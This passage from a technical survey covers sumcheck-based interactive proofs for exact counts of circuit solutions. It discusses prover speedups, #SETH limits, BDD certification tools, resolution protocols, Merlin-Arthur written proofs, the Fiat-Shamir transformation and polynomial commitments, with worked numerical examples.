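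The number of stored values is (d + 1)^v, so v cannot be large, but even a few rounds make a considerable difference. Dao and colleagues tested the method in Jolt, a system for proving that a computer program ran correctly. Their test programs computed the hash function SHA-256 up to 8,192 times in a row. In one of Jolt's sumchecks, the step made the prover 4.1 to 6 times as fast while memory was plentiful. The fastest variant also replaces several rounds of the protocol with one round of higher degree, which slightly increases the verifier's work. Together with the other improvements, it was up to 10.9 times as fast as the original prover while memory was plentiful. On the largest test, where the original ran short of memory, it was 57.9 times as fast, taking 2.1 seconds instead of 121. A low-memory version took about 2.7 times as long as the fastest variant but needed 0.018 GB of additional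 memory instead of 8.6 GB.

A prover for exact counts would probably gain less. Jolt uses a 256-bit field, but a 61-bit prime is enough for counts over up to 60 input bits, and elements of that smaller field already fit in a machine word. The same paper also gives a faster method for multiplying many factors, which reduces the multiplications per term from the order of d² to d log d for d factors. This is a fivefold reduction with 32 factors, but it doesn't help with the two or three factors in a GKR layer.

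### Faster hardware

Within a round, the prover treats every pair of table entries the same way, which suits graphics processors (GPUs) and specialised chips. *zkPHIRE* (Daftardar, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compares running times for a sumcheck on the polynomial (AB − C) · f, where each letter stands for a table of 2^24 entries. A conventional processor with four threads took 6.77 seconds and an Nvidia A100 GPU took 0.57 seconds. The paper's own chip design, which has been simulated but not built, would take 7.6 milliseconds, making it 891 times as fast as the conventional processor.

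A full count over 2^30 inputs for a circuit with 10,000 gates involves about 10^13 gate values, 640,000 times the number of entries in one of these tables. If time grew in proportion and memory were no obstacle, one such sumcheck over all the gate values would take roughly four days on the GPU and 81 minutes on the simulated chip. Both used 255-bit numbers, so smaller primes should reduce these times.

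The prover's bottleneck depends on the hardware. Narang, Daftardar and Reagen (2026), in *zkDuel*, find that on GPUs with 256-bit fields the main bottleneck is arithmetic, not moving data. Each field multiplication takes 64 multiplications of 32-bit pieces, plus carrying and reduction. They achieved a speedup of 1.55 to 1.75 times by replacing some field multiplications with additions. If a line has the values a and b at 0 and 1, its value at 2 is b + (b − a), and each further value takes only another addition of b − a. The simulated chip has so many multipliers that memory bandwidth becomes the bottleneck instead, especially for low-degree polynomials.

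Sumcheck is also considered awkward for hardware because no round can begin before the previous challenge is known. Mo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Proofs Meet Hardware*, tested this view by comparing sumcheck with the number theoretic transform, a finite-field version of the Fourier transform on which many competing proof systems rely. Given the same on-chip memory and bandwidth, sumcheck was generally faster for high-degree polynomials, but the transform could be faster on medium-sized problems of low degree.

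Some of the reported speedups don't help with counting. *GPU Acceleration of the Sum-Check Protocol Over Towers of Binary Fields* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPU prover that is 1.62 to 1.81 times as fast as an earlier one, which was five times as fast as the same algorithm on a CPU. But the prover works over fields of characteristic 2, where you can tell from the sum only whether the count is odd or even.

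All these gains are modest when measured in input bits. A factor of 57.9 allows about six more bits, and a factor of 891 allows about ten.

### Why no general shortcut is likely

An honest prover must compute the count, because its first message states the count. Anyone could therefore count by running the prover's program and reading that message, so a fast prover would also give a fast counting method. If exact counting takes about 2^n steps for some circuits, so does proving the count.

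Nobody has proved that it does, but two widely used assumptions make this precise, namely the counting versions of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) and the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH). ETH and SETH concern the time needed to decide whether a formula is satisfiable. Both apply to formulas made of clauses joined by AND, each an OR of a fixed number of variables or negated variables.

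- **#ETH.** There is a constant c above 1 such that no algorithm can count the satisfying assignments of every formula with n variables and three-literal clauses in fewer than c^n steps.
- **#SETH.** For every constant c below 2, there is a clause length k such that no algorithm can count the satisfying assignments of every formula with n variables and clauses of length k in about c^n steps.

#ETH would still allow an algorithm that takes 1.5^n steps. For n = 50, that is about 640 million steps instead of 10^15, and if each step took 10,000 gate operations, the 357 years in the table would become less than two hours. #SETH rules out any such improvement for circuits in general, including a prover that handles every circuit in 1.99^n steps times a fixed power of S. It applies to circuits because, for fixed k, a formula with n variables has only polynomially many different clauses of length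 k, so it is a circuit of polynomial size.

#SETH lets the clause length k grow because known algorithms beat 2^n for every fixed k, but their advantage shrinks as k increases. The hypothesis amounts to assuming that this shrinkage is unavoidable.

The counting versions are safer assumptions than the original ones. An algorithm that counts satisfying assignments also decides whether there are any, so ETH implies #ETH and SETH implies #SETH. The converses are not known, and a fast satisfiability algorithm that could not count would not refute #ETH or #SETH. An even weaker assumption is enough for general circuits, because they include these formulas as special cases. If these assumptions were false, the prover would be faster and the verifier would be just as hard to deceive.

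#SETH concerns the hardest circuits, so it does not rule out a much faster prover for circuits with helpful structure, such as those with a small binary decision diagram (a graph that merges equal subproblems).

### Proving is not much harder than counting

Conversely, anyone who can count quickly for every circuit can also do the prover's work quickly. Suppose the prover has a counting oracle, which returns the exact count of any circuit in one step. To evaluate a round polynomial, the prover must sum g over all 0/1 settings of the remaining variables, with the earlier variables set to their challenges. Each value of g is a number from 0 to p − 1 rather than a bit, so the sum is not immediately a count.

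The prover can turn the sum into a count by adding a second input, a number k between 0 and p − 1. It builds a circuit that computes g modulo p and outputs 1 if k is smaller than the result. If g has the value v at some setting, exactly v choices of k make the new circuit output 1. The new circuit's count is therefore the sum the prover needs.

In round 2 of the honest run, for example, the value of the round polynomial at 1 is g(7, 1, 0) + g(7, 1, 1) = 7 + 1 = 8. The new circuit takes x3 and k as inputs. It outputs 1 for seven values of k when x3 = 0 and for one value when x3 = 1, so the oracle also returns 8.

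The prover needs at most d + 1 such questions per round, or n(d + 1) in total. Each new circuit replaces every gate of the original with a block of gates that does the corresponding arithmetic modulo p, so its size is about S times the size of one block. The block's size grows only polynomially with the number of bits in p. With the oracle, the honest prover therefore runs in polynomial time whenever d is polynomial.

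In practice, a good counting program may still be too slow to serve as a prover. These programs are fast when they can exploit the structure of a formula, and a circuit with many multiplications modulo p may have lost that structure.

Lund and colleagues left open whether an oracle for satisfiability would be enough for the prover. The problem is difficult even when the claimed count is zero. For an unsatisfiable formula, g is 0 on every 0/1 input, so the first round polynomial is 0 at 0 and at 1, but it can be nonzero elsewhere if its degree is 2 or more. After the first random challenge, the prover usually has to compute exact nonzero sums, and a yes-or-no answer about satisfiability does not provide them.

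## Can the prover avoid going through every input?

The prover can avoid going through every input if the circuit has enough structure that many inputs lead to the same subproblem. In the running example, (x1 AND x2) OR x3, the value of x2 no longer matters once x1 is 0, so both values of x2 leave the same subproblem. A counting method can solve it once instead of once per input.

### Counting on a diagram

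A binary decision diagram (BDD) is a graph that represents a Boolean function by testing the input bits in a fixed order. Each node tests one bit and has one arrow for 0 and one for 1, and every path ends at a leaf that gives the output. Nodes that compute the same function of the remaining bits are merged, and a node whose two arrows lead to the same place is removed. Each function then has exactly one diagram for a given order.

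The diagram of the running example has three nodes and starts at the x1 node, which leads to the x3 node if x1 = 0 and to the x2 node if x1 = 1. The x2 node leads to the x3 node if x2 = 0 and to the leaf 1 if x2 = 1. To count, we work upwards from the leaves and give each node the average of the two values below it. The x3 node gets 1/2, the x2 node gets 3/4 and the x1 node gets 5/8, which is the output probability.

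The saving is large for the majority function, which outputs 1 if more than half its input bits are 1. With 101 input bits, each node only has to record how many ones and how many zeros have appeared so far. The answer is settled once either count reaches 51, so each count runs from 0 to 50, and the diagram needs only 51 × 51 = 2,601 nodes to cover about 2.5 × 10^30 possible inputs. In general, the number of nodes grows in proportion to n² for n input bits.

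The order of the tests can greatly affect the size of the diagram. Suppose a circuit takes 50 pairs of bits and outputs 1 if both bits of some pair are 1. A diagram that tests the bits pair by pair has 100 nodes. A diagram that tests the first bit of every pair before any of the second bits has over 10^15 nodes, because it needs a different node for each combination of first bits. Finding the best order is NP-hard.

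A program builds the diagram of a circuit gate by gate. To combine the diagrams of a gate's two inputs, a procedure called Apply starts at the two roots and moves down both diagrams together. It stores the result for each pair of nodes it meets, so its running time is at most proportional to the product of the two sizes. The total running time depends on the sizes of the diagrams for all the gates. For example, the final diagram of an unsatisfiable circuit is a single leaf 0, but the diagrams for earlier gates may be huge.

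### Why a fast count is not yet a proof

We can also use a BDD to evaluate the circuit's multilinear extension. At a node that tests x, we replace the average with (1 − x) times the value below the 0 arrow plus x times the value below the 1 arrow. At the point (7, 10, 4) modulo 101, the x3 node of the running example has the value 4, and the x2 node has −9 · 4 + 10 = −26. The x1 node then has −6 · 4 + 7 · (−26) = −206, which is 97 modulo 101, the same value as in the honest run.

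If the diagram is small, the prover could therefore quickly answer every round of a sumcheck on the multilinear extension. The verifier's final check is again the difficulty, because the verifier cannot evaluate the extension without building the diagram too.

The polynomial from the gate rules would make the final check easy, but the diagram doesn't determine that polynomial. For example, x1 AND x1 has the same diagram as x1, but the gate rules give x1² for x1 AND x1 and x1 for x1 alone. After counting with a BDD, an ordinary sumcheck prover would have to go back through the truth table to compute its messages. Couillard and colleagues suggest that this is why practical reasoning tools had not used interactive proofs.

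The degree-reduction protocol described above returns to the multilinear extension after every gate, so the prover can compute many of its answers from ordinary BDDs. The remaining answers concern the stages between a gate and its last reduction, when the polynomial can still have degree 2 in some variables and an ordinary BDD cannot represent it.

### Half-finished diagrams

Couillard and colleagues found that a BDD program already passes through these stages while it combines two diagrams. They represent the stages by extending BDDs with product nodes. A product node stands for a pair of ordinary nodes that Apply has not yet combined. If those nodes have values u and v, the product node has value uv for an AND gate and u + v − uv for an OR gate.

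Apply normally follows one path to the bottom before it starts the next. The modified version works through the diagram level by level:

1. It starts with a single product node for the two roots. The polynomial of this node is the gate's polynomial before any reduction.
2. At the level of a variable x, it replaces each product node with an ordinary node that tests x. The two arrows lead to new product nodes, one for x = 0 and one for x = 1.
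3. After the last level, no product nodes remain, and the result is the ordinary BDD of the gate.

If p is the polynomial before step 2, the polynomial afterwards is (1 − x)p(0) + xp(1). This is exactly the reduction in x.

The parity circuit from the earlier example, (x1 OR x2) AND NOT (x1 AND x2), shows the correspondence. Suppose the diagram tests x2 first. At the start, the single product node has the polynomial (x1 + x2 − x1x2)(1 − x1x2). Setting x1 = 7 and leaving x2 open as X gives 42X² − 55X + 7, the second message in that example. After the first level, the root tests x2 and has two product nodes below it, with the values x1 and 1 − x1. Setting x2 = 1/2 averages these values, which gives 1/2 for every x1. This is the constant 51 that the prover sent first.

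The prover therefore gets all the polynomials with no work beyond building the diagrams. It stores only the last stage and a log of the changes, which it undoes as the protocol works back towards the inputs.

The prover still has to evaluate the stages at the verifier's random points. There are up to n reductions per gate, so evaluating each stage from scratch could take n times as long as building the diagrams. But only two neighbouring levels change from one challenge to the next, so the prover can reuse the values for the rest. If counting with BDDs takes time T, this keeps the prover's total time of order T. The verifier's time grows as n² times the size of the circuit, however large the diagrams become.

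### Tests on quantified formulas

Couillard and colleagues implemented the prover in a library called blic and used it to build a solver for quantified Boolean formulas, which contain "for all" and "there is" conditions. "For all y" becomes an AND of two copies of the formula, one with y = 0 and one with y = 1, and "there is a y" becomes an OR of the same two copies. Their tests therefore involved deciding whether formulas were true, not computing large counts.

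blic solved 96 of 172 formulas from a 2022 solver competition, with ten minutes allowed for each. Of the established solvers, CAQE solved 98 but produced no certificates, while the certifying solvers PGBDDQ and DepQBF solved 91 and 87. Certification added 2.8 times the time needed to compute the diagrams. The error probability never exceeded 10^−8.9, or about 1 in 800 million. The choice of formulas favoured BDDs, because Couillard and colleagues left out a competition track with many variables, on which BDD solvers do poorly.

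They also compared blic with PGBDDQ, another BDD-based solver, on formulas that describe a domino-placing game:

| Size of game | Solving and certifying, blic | Solving and certifying, PGBDDQ | Data sent, blic | Proof size, PGBDDQ | Verifier, blic | Proof checker, PGBDDQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 s | 3.67 s | 1.2 MiB | 8.5 MiB | 0.01 s | 3.8 s |
| 20 | 0.54 s | 82.9 s | 11.6 MiB | 199 MiB | 0.07 s | 80 s |
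| 40 | 25.2 s | 4,864 s | 132 MiB | 7,465 MiB | 0.95 s | 5,141 s |

Part of the difference arises because PGBDDQ and its checker are written in Python and blic in C++. But the gap in the amount of data also widens with the size of the game, from a factor of 7 to 56. Blic's advantage disappears for formulas with many variables and very small diagrams, where a written proof is short anyway.

blic always computes modulo 2^61 − 1, so it cannot establish larger counts exactly. Couillard and colleagues suggest that the prover could state the full count first and the verifier could then choose a random prime. For a circuit with 100 inputs, the difference between a false count and the true one is less than 2^100, so at most one prime above 2^60 divides it. A random prime of that size almost never hides the error, and a single run could replace the separate runs for fixed primes.

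### A successor that uses less memory

blic needs a lot of memory. It builds the diagrams from the inputs to the output, but the protocol asks about them in the opposite order, so it can't delete any of them until the end. Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026), in *iSMC*, address this in a model checker, a program that decides whether a system such as a hardware design has a required property. The solver records its sequence of BDD operations, and the protocol checks this record as one large circuit. The protocol also accepts claims about exact counts.

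On 53 hardware benchmarks that iSMC could solve within 15 minutes, solving and certifying took twice as long on average as solving alone. The verifier took at most 3.6 seconds, and the error probability stayed below about 1 in 4 million. Compared with a version built on blic, iSMC was 2.26 times as fast on average and used about one sixteenth of the memory.

However, Czerner and colleagues save that memory by running the protocol from the inputs to the output, so the prover can delete diagrams as it goes. The prover then knows the challenges in advance, which would let it cheat, just as it would in ordinary sumcheck. The reversed protocol is sound only if the prover forgets earlier questions. That assumption may be reasonable for merely buggy software, but not for a dishonest prover.

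The overhead of certification also depends on which BDD solver serves as the baseline. iSMC's solver was 5.84 times slower on average than NuSMV, an established model checker that produces no certificates. The main reason is that iSMC lacks the relational product, an operation that joins two diagrams and eliminates variables in one step. Nobody has yet found a direct way to certify this operation interactively.

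### When the count is zero

Modern satisfiability solvers don't use BDDs, and many of their proofs use resolution, which combines the clauses (A OR x) and (B OR NOT x) into (A OR B). *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2024) gives an interactive protocol for the Davis-Putnam procedure, a resolution method from the 1960s. The procedure removes one variable x at a time by combining every clause that contains x with every clause that contains NOT x, then deleting the originals. The formula is unsatisfiable exactly when an empty clause is left at the end.

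The protocol needs an unusual translation into polynomials, in which 0 stands for true. A clause becomes the product of its literals and a formula becomes the sum of its clauses. The literal x becomes 1 − x, but NOT x becomes x³ instead of x. With the other variables fixed, the polynomial then has the form

a(1 − x) + bx³ + c,

where a comes from the clauses with x, b from those with NOT x, and c from the rest. Removing x by resolution turns this into ab + c. The verifier can read a and b off the coefficients of x and x³, so it can calculate ab + c itself. If NOT x became x, the polynomial would be (b − a)x + a + c, which does not determine ab + c.

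For the unsatisfiable formula "x AND NOT x", the polynomial is (1 − x) + x³, so a = b = 1 and c = 0. Removing x gives 1, which stands for one empty clause.

The protocol starts from the final number of empty clauses and works back to the original formula. At each step the prover sends a polynomial in one variable, and the verifier applies the rule, checks the claimed value and picks a random number for the variable. The modulus doesn't have to exceed the final number, which can be enormous. If the formula is satisfiable, the final number is 0 modulo every prime, so any nonzero remainder proves the formula is unsatisfiable.

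In tests, the prover was slower than in conventional certification by a nearly constant factor, while the verifier was faster by several orders of magnitude. But Czerner and colleagues point out that the protocol has no practical use yet, because modern solvers are several orders of magnitude faster than Davis-Putnam.

*A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* extends the idea to arbitrary resolution proofs. Its protocol, ResCertify, needs two provers that cannot communicate, or one prover that the verifier trusts to answer some questions without using its memory. The tests used 2,890 unsatisfiable formulas with up to 250 variables and left out the part of the protocol that checks the format of the proof. For the larger formulas, the verifier was about 1,000 times as fast as a conventional proof checker. The prover took about 150 times as long as the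 solver took to find the proof.

Resolution protocols are hard to adapt to other counts, because removing a variable preserves whether a formula is satisfiable but not how many solutions it has. For example, the formula "x OR y" has three solutions, but removing x leaves no clauses, so the new formula has two solutions, one for each value of y.

Modern counting programs, called model counters, often translate a formula into a structured form that makes counting easy. These programs can produce written proofs, as in *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (2025). An interactive protocol for model counters would need to check the translation without reading all of it. The ResCertify paper (November 2026) lists only two earlier interactive protocols specific to automated reasoning, the BDD and Davis-Putnam protocols, and neither covers modern model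 counters.

### From one neuron to a network

A threshold neuron multiplies its input bits by fixed weights, adds the results and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold. If the weights are integers whose absolute values add up to W, the partial sum after each bit can take at most W + 1 values. When two settings of the bits read so far give the same partial sum, the output depends on the remaining bits in the same way, so both settings can share a node. The diagram therefore needs at most W + 1 nodes per input variable. With 100 inputs and weights between −7 and 7, W is at most 700, and the diagram has at most about 70,000 nodes.

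The prover has to build a diagram for every gate in the neuron's circuit. These diagrams stay small too if the circuit adds the terms one at a time, in the order the diagrams test the inputs, because each gate then depends only on one partial sum and the next input.

A layer of neurons is much harder, because the diagram may have to keep track of all the partial sums at once. k neurons can have about (W + 1)^k combinations of partial sums. With 100 inputs and weights of 1 or −1, W is 100, and 15 neurons allow about 10^30 combinations, nearly as many as the 2^100 inputs. The diagram can be smaller if later layers make some of the combinations equivalent, so its actual size has to be measured.

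Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *BDD4BNN*, did this for binarized networks, in which weights and activations are 1 or −1. Each hidden neuron tests whether at least k of its n inputs have the preferred value, which takes on the order of k(n − k) nodes. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits in shrunken black-and-white images, and compiled them into BDDs with one diagram for each digit. For the full set of possible images, the results were:

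| Pixels | Neurons in hidden layers | Accuracy | Possible images | Time | BDD nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | 12% | 512 | about 0 s | 288 |
| 16 | 32 | 29% | 65,536 | 0.78 s | 18,864 |
| 16 | 64 and 32 | 25% | 65,536 | 28 s | 17,636 |
| 36 | 15 and 10 | 27% | 7 × 10^10 | 3 hours | 152,830,875 |
| 64 | 10 | 49% | 2 × 10^19 | over 8 hours | not finished |

With 16 pixels, the diagrams had one node for every three or four images, so they saved very little. With 36 pixels, they had one for about every 450 images. All the networks that finished were poor classifiers. For comparison, guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

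Zhang and colleagues could handle much larger networks when they considered only images that differ from a given one in at most r pixels. One network had 784 pixels, four hidden layers of 30 to 50 neurons and an accuracy of 88%. For r = 6, each region contains about 3 × 10^14 images, but the diagrams took 238 seconds on average and had 2.9 million nodes. For a network with 100 pixels and a single hidden layer of 100 neurons, the method ran out of memory on all ten test images at r = 6, although each region had only about 1.3 billion images. Trying every image would have been better here. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of neurons per layer probably matters most, which fits the exponent k in the bound.

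The exact counts also revealed errors in NPAQ, a tool that estimates how many images in such a region a network misclassifies. NPAQ was set to give estimates within a factor of 1.8 of the true number at least 80% of the time, but its estimates were that close in only 89 of 115 cases (77%).

BDD4BNN does not certify its counts. It joins the layers of a network with relational products, the operation that iSMC lacks. A prover based on the existing protocols would therefore have to replace each product with a series of simpler steps, and the intermediate diagrams could then be larger than those Zhang and colleagues measured.

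## Can the proof be written down and checked later?

A sumcheck transcript for a circuit with 40 inputs takes up less than two kilobytes, so the verifier could easily save it and show it to others. But it convinces only readers who trust that the challenges were random and that the prover did not know them in advance.

A forger can write a record of the false count 6 for the running example, (x1 AND x2) OR x3, that passes every check. The forger fixes the first challenge at 7 and then uses the polynomial 32X + 88 from earlier. In a genuine conversation, each polynomial comes before its challenge, but the written record doesn't show that order.

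A reader could rely on the record if the challenges came from a public source that neither party controls, such as a lottery, and if each draw took place after the prover published its latest polynomial. A circuit with 40 inputs would require 40 draws.

### A written proof with a single challenge

Williams (2016), in *Strong ETH Breaks With Merlin and Arthur*, found a written proof of an exact count that every reader can check with a random number of their own. It is a Merlin-Arthur proof, in which the prover (Merlin) writes one message and the verifier (Arthur) then tosses coins and decides without asking anything further. For a circuit with n inputs and polynomial g, it works as follows:

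1. Split the variables into two halves. Number the 0/1 settings of the first half from 0 to K − 1, where K = 2^(n/2).
2. For each variable in the first half, find a polynomial in a new variable t that gives the variable's bit at each of these numbers. Its degree is at most K − 1.
3. The prover substitutes these polynomials into g and sums over all settings of the second half. The result, R(t), has only one variable, and its value at each number from 0 to K − 1 is the count for that setting of the first half. The prover writes down the coefficients.
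4. The reader picks a random field element t and computes R(t) independently, by going through the K settings of the second half. The written polynomial must have the same value at t.
5. The reader evaluates the written polynomial at 0, 1, ..., K − 1 and adds up the values to get the count.

The running example has three variables, so let t encode x1 and x2, with the settings 00, 01, 10 and 11 numbered from 0 to 3. Then t(t − 1)(7 − 2t)/6 gives x1 and t(t − 2)(2t − 5)/3 gives x2. Summing g over x3 leaves x1x2 + 1, so the prover writes down

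R(t) = 1 + t²(t − 1)(t − 2)(2t − 5)(7 − 2t)/18.

A reader who picks t = 5 gets x1 = −10 and x2 = 25. At that point, g is −250 when x3 = 0 and 1 when x3 = 1. These values sum to −249, which is 54 modulo 101, and the written polynomial also equals 54 at t = 5. The written polynomial's values at 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 1, 1 and 2, which sum to 5. Any false polynomial of degree at most 6 agrees with R at no more than 6 of the 101 points.

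For a circuit with 40 inputs, K is about a million. If the circuit has 10,000 gates, step 4 takes a million passes through them. That is about ten seconds on a machine that would need 127 days to do the count itself. If g has degree 3 in each variable, R has degree up to 63 million, so the proof is about 500 MB at 8 bytes per coefficient. Fast algorithms for step 5 evaluate the polynomial at all million points in time proportional to the length of the proof, up to logarithmic factors. With arithmetic modulo 2^61 − 1, a false polynomial passes with probability at most 1 in 37 billion.

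In ordinary sumcheck, the prover sends only 1,280 bytes for the same circuit. Adding two inputs also doubles the written proof's length and the reader's work. With 100 inputs, K would exceed 10^15.

A shorter proof means more work for the reader. If t encodes only 10 of the 40 variables, the proof shrinks to about 250 kilobytes, but the reader has to go through the 2^30 settings of the other 30, which takes about three hours. Williams shows that c rounds of interaction reduce both the proof length and the reader's work to about 2^(n/(c+1)), so three rounds bring the number of points for 40 inputs down from a million to 1,024. If the parties handle one variable at a time, the protocol is ordinary sumcheck.

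### Deep circuits, and the work of writing the proof

The length of the proof is proportional to the degree of g, which can double at every gate on the way to the output. Williams's theorem therefore covers circuits whose depth grows more slowly than n. The Tseitin encoding, which makes ordinary sumcheck work for deep circuits, does not help here because it adds a variable for every gate. If the circuit has more gates than inputs, half the total number of variables is more than n, and the proof would be longer than the circuit's truth table.

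To find the coefficients in the example with 40 inputs, the prover needs about 63 million values of R, and each takes as long to compute as the reader's ten-second test. One machine would need about 21 years, and a thousand machines about eight days. *How proofs are prepared at Camelot* builds on Williams's proof and divides the work among machines in this way. The values form an error-correcting code, so the machines can find and repair wrong values if there are not too many.

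Russell Impagliazzo and others had conjectured that no proof system with coin tosses and a fixed number of rounds could show formulas to be unsatisfiable much faster than in 2^n steps. Williams's proof refutes this but leaves open the corresponding hypothesis for proofs that a reader checks without coins. Without a random t, the obvious method to check the proof is to compare the written polynomial with R at more points than its degree. This requires at least 2^(n/2) points at about 2^(n/2) steps each, which is 2^n steps again.

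Merlin could also write down a program instead of a polynomial. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* works out what would follow if certain hard algebraic or counting problems had small circuits. In one version, which proves unsatisfiability, Merlin sends such a circuit and Arthur runs sumcheck alone, drawing the challenges and using the circuit to compute the prover's replies. Using a wrong circuit is equivalent to facing a cheating prover, so the usual soundness bound applies. In another version, Merlin sends circuits for the permanent, and Arthur uses them to compute the number of satisfying assignments modulo a large prime. Merlin's message depends only on the number of variables, so the same message would work for every formula of that size with few enough clauses. No known circuits are small enough to make this practical.

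### Challenges from a hash function

A hash function turns any file into a short string of bits that looks random. The same file always gives the same string, but even a slight change gives an unrelated one. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed using such a function in place of the verifier's coin flips. Cryptographers now use this method, called the Fiat-Shamir transformation, widely. In electronic voting, for example, it lets voters prove that an encrypted ballot is well formed without interacting with a verifier, as *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) explains.

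For sumcheck, the prover hashes the circuit, the claimed count and the first round polynomial to get the first challenge. It then computes the second round polynomial, adds it to the text and hashes everything again to get the second challenge. The finished proof is the claimed count and the n round polynomials. A reader recomputes the challenges and makes the usual checks. The forger's trick no longer works directly, because 32X + 88 helps only if the challenge is 7, and the hash will probably give a different one.

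The hash must cover everything the prover has chosen so far. If it left out the first round polynomial, the prover would know the first challenge in advance and could cheat as before. If it left out the circuit, the prover could choose any consistent polynomials, compute the challenges and then look for a circuit whose polynomial has the required value at the point given by the challenges. *VRMaaS* (2026), which describes a system for proving how a model scored an AI's answers, warns of such "weak" versions of the transformation. Its prototype hashes the full public statement and all the prover's earlier messages before computing each challenge. Orrù (2026), in *Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, has drafted a general specification so that developers don't have to design this step themselves.

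Hashing also lets a cheating prover try again in private. In the running example, it can choose among 101 first polynomials that fit the false count 6. Of these, 100 agree with the honest polynomial at exactly one point, and each has a 1 in 101 chance of hashing to that point, its lucky challenge. With probability 63%, at least one of them does. If none does, the prover can search again in the second round.

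The field therefore has to be much larger than in the interactive protocol. If the hash function behaves like a random function, each hash the prover computes gives a lucky challenge with probability at most d/p, so a prover that computes q hashes succeeds with probability at most about (q + n)d/p. With d = 3 and a prime near 2^61, one machine that tries a billion hashes per second would need about 24 years on average, and a thousand machines would need nine days.

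A larger field of the same characteristic solves this problem. In a field with p² elements, for p near 2^61, even a billion of these machines would need about 56 billion years. The total still gives the count modulo p. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* describes a system that builds each challenge from four elements of the smaller field instead of two. With p² elements, the proof for 40 inputs takes about 2.5 kilobytes, compared with 500 MB for Williams's.

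This bound uses the fact that a cheating prover in sumcheck needs a lucky challenge in some particular round. *How hard are verifiable delay functions?* (2022) cites a general result that allows the cheating probability to grow by a factor of q^k for a protocol with k rounds and a prover who computes q hashes. For 40 rounds and 2^60 hashes, this factor is 2^2400, which would make the guarantee worthless.

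### What a real hash function guarantees

Interactive sumcheck is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, a property that *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) defines as statistical soundness. If a hash function generates the challenges instead, a sufficiently powerful prover can search until it finds challenges that let a false claim pass. The proof is then sound only against provers with limited computing power. This is called computational soundness, and cryptographers call such a proof an argument.

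The limit must be well above the honest prover's own work, which is about 2^55 operations for 40 inputs and 10,000 gates. Cryptographers usually aim for attacks to require about 2^128 operations, which is far more than that.

The estimate (q + n)d/p holds in the random oracle model, which assumes a public function with truly random outputs. A real hash function is a fixed, short program, so its outputs are not random, and a security proof in this model does not automatically apply to it. The machine-checked soundness proof for GKR covers the interactive protocol but not the Fiat-Shamir step.

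In *SNARGs for Bounded Depth Computations and PPAD Hardness from Sub-Exponential LWE*, Jawale, Kalai and colleagues (2020) constructed hash functions that make the transformation sound for both sumcheck and GKR without a random oracle. Their proof assumes that a problem called learning with errors (LWE) is hard even for attackers who run for sub-exponential time, which is a stronger assumption than usual. In LWE, one has to find secret numbers from many linear equations modulo some integer, each with a small random error. Without the errors, ordinary elimination would solve the equations quickly.

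Jawale and colleagues can avoid the random oracle because the hash function needs only one property of a random function. In each round of sumcheck, at most d challenges help a prover that sends a given false polynomial. The hash function is sufficient if nobody can feasibly find a false polynomial that hashes to one of its own helpful challenges.

Kalai, Lombardi and Vaikuntanathan (2022), in *SNARGs and PPAD Hardness from the Decisional Diffie-Hellman Assumption*, later obtained the same kind of result by assuming that a different problem is hard. In this problem, an attacker is given a group element g and the powers g^a and g^b, and must tell g^(ab) from a random group element. Anyone who can compute discrete logarithms, that is, recover a from g^a, can solve it.

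Practical systems generally use standard hash functions such as SHA-3 instead of these special constructions, and their designers assume that the guarantee carries over from the random oracle model.

### Committing to a polynomial

The verifier must read the whole circuit to do its final evaluation of g. Polynomial commitments, which also shorten the messages in the divide-and-conquer version of sumcheck, can remove this requirement. The prover commits to a polynomial that describes the circuit's wiring or a network's weights, and later proves the polynomial's value at the verifier's random point. A proof about a million secret numbers then needs only the short commitment and a few such values.

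Many commitments combine a hash function with an error-correcting code. Suppose the prover wants to commit to the table 3, 8 modulo 101. It treats the entries as the coefficients of f(X) = 3 + 8X and evaluates f at 1, 10, −1 and −10, which gives 11, 83, 96 and 24. It hashes these values in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and publishes the final hash. Later it can reveal any of the values together with the other hashes needed to recompute the published one. To change a value without being caught, it would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

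The table's multilinear extension at a point r is 3 + 5r, and the prover can show its value at r = 7 from these four numbers. In *Sable* (2026), a sumcheck-based proof system for language models, the values a at ω and b at −ω combine into

(a + b)/2 + r((a − b)/(2ω) − (a + b)/2).

At the points 1 and −1, a = 11 and b = 96, which is −5 modulo 101. Then (a + b)/2 is 3, (a − b)/2 is 8, and the result is 3 + 7 · (8 − 3) = 38. The values at 10 and −10 also give 38. A longer table takes several such steps, each of which fixes one variable, as the sumcheck prover does when it halves its table. The verifier checks the steps at random positions and will probably find an inconsistency if the committed numbers are far from the values of any polynomial of the right degree.

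Other commitments use elliptic curves, whose points can be added. The prover commits to a number m by publishing m·G + s·H, where G and H are fixed points and s is random. If the prover knew a number x for which H = x·G, it could replace m with m + x and s with s − 1 without changing the published point. The commitment is therefore binding only if the prover cannot compute x, the discrete logarithm of H with respect to G.

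### Keeping the circuit secret

If the prover wants to hide the circuit, a commitment alone is not enough, because the round polynomials also reveal information. In the running example, the first round polynomial is X + 2, which shows that the circuit outputs 1 on two inputs with x1 = 0 and on three with x1 = 1.

To prevent this, the prover also commits to a random masking polynomial h before the first challenge and states its sum over all 0/1 inputs. The verifier picks a random number ρ, and the parties run sumcheck on h + ρg. The randomness in h hides g. If the claim about either sum is false, the claimed combined total is also false for all but at most one value of ρ. *zkComposer* (2026) describes a similar method for GKR, where the prover commits to the input and the masking polynomials before the protocol begins.

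The reader then learns the exact count for the committed circuit and almost nothing else about it. The commitment doesn't show that this circuit is the one in use, so the reader needs separate evidence for that.

### Circuits built around the hash function

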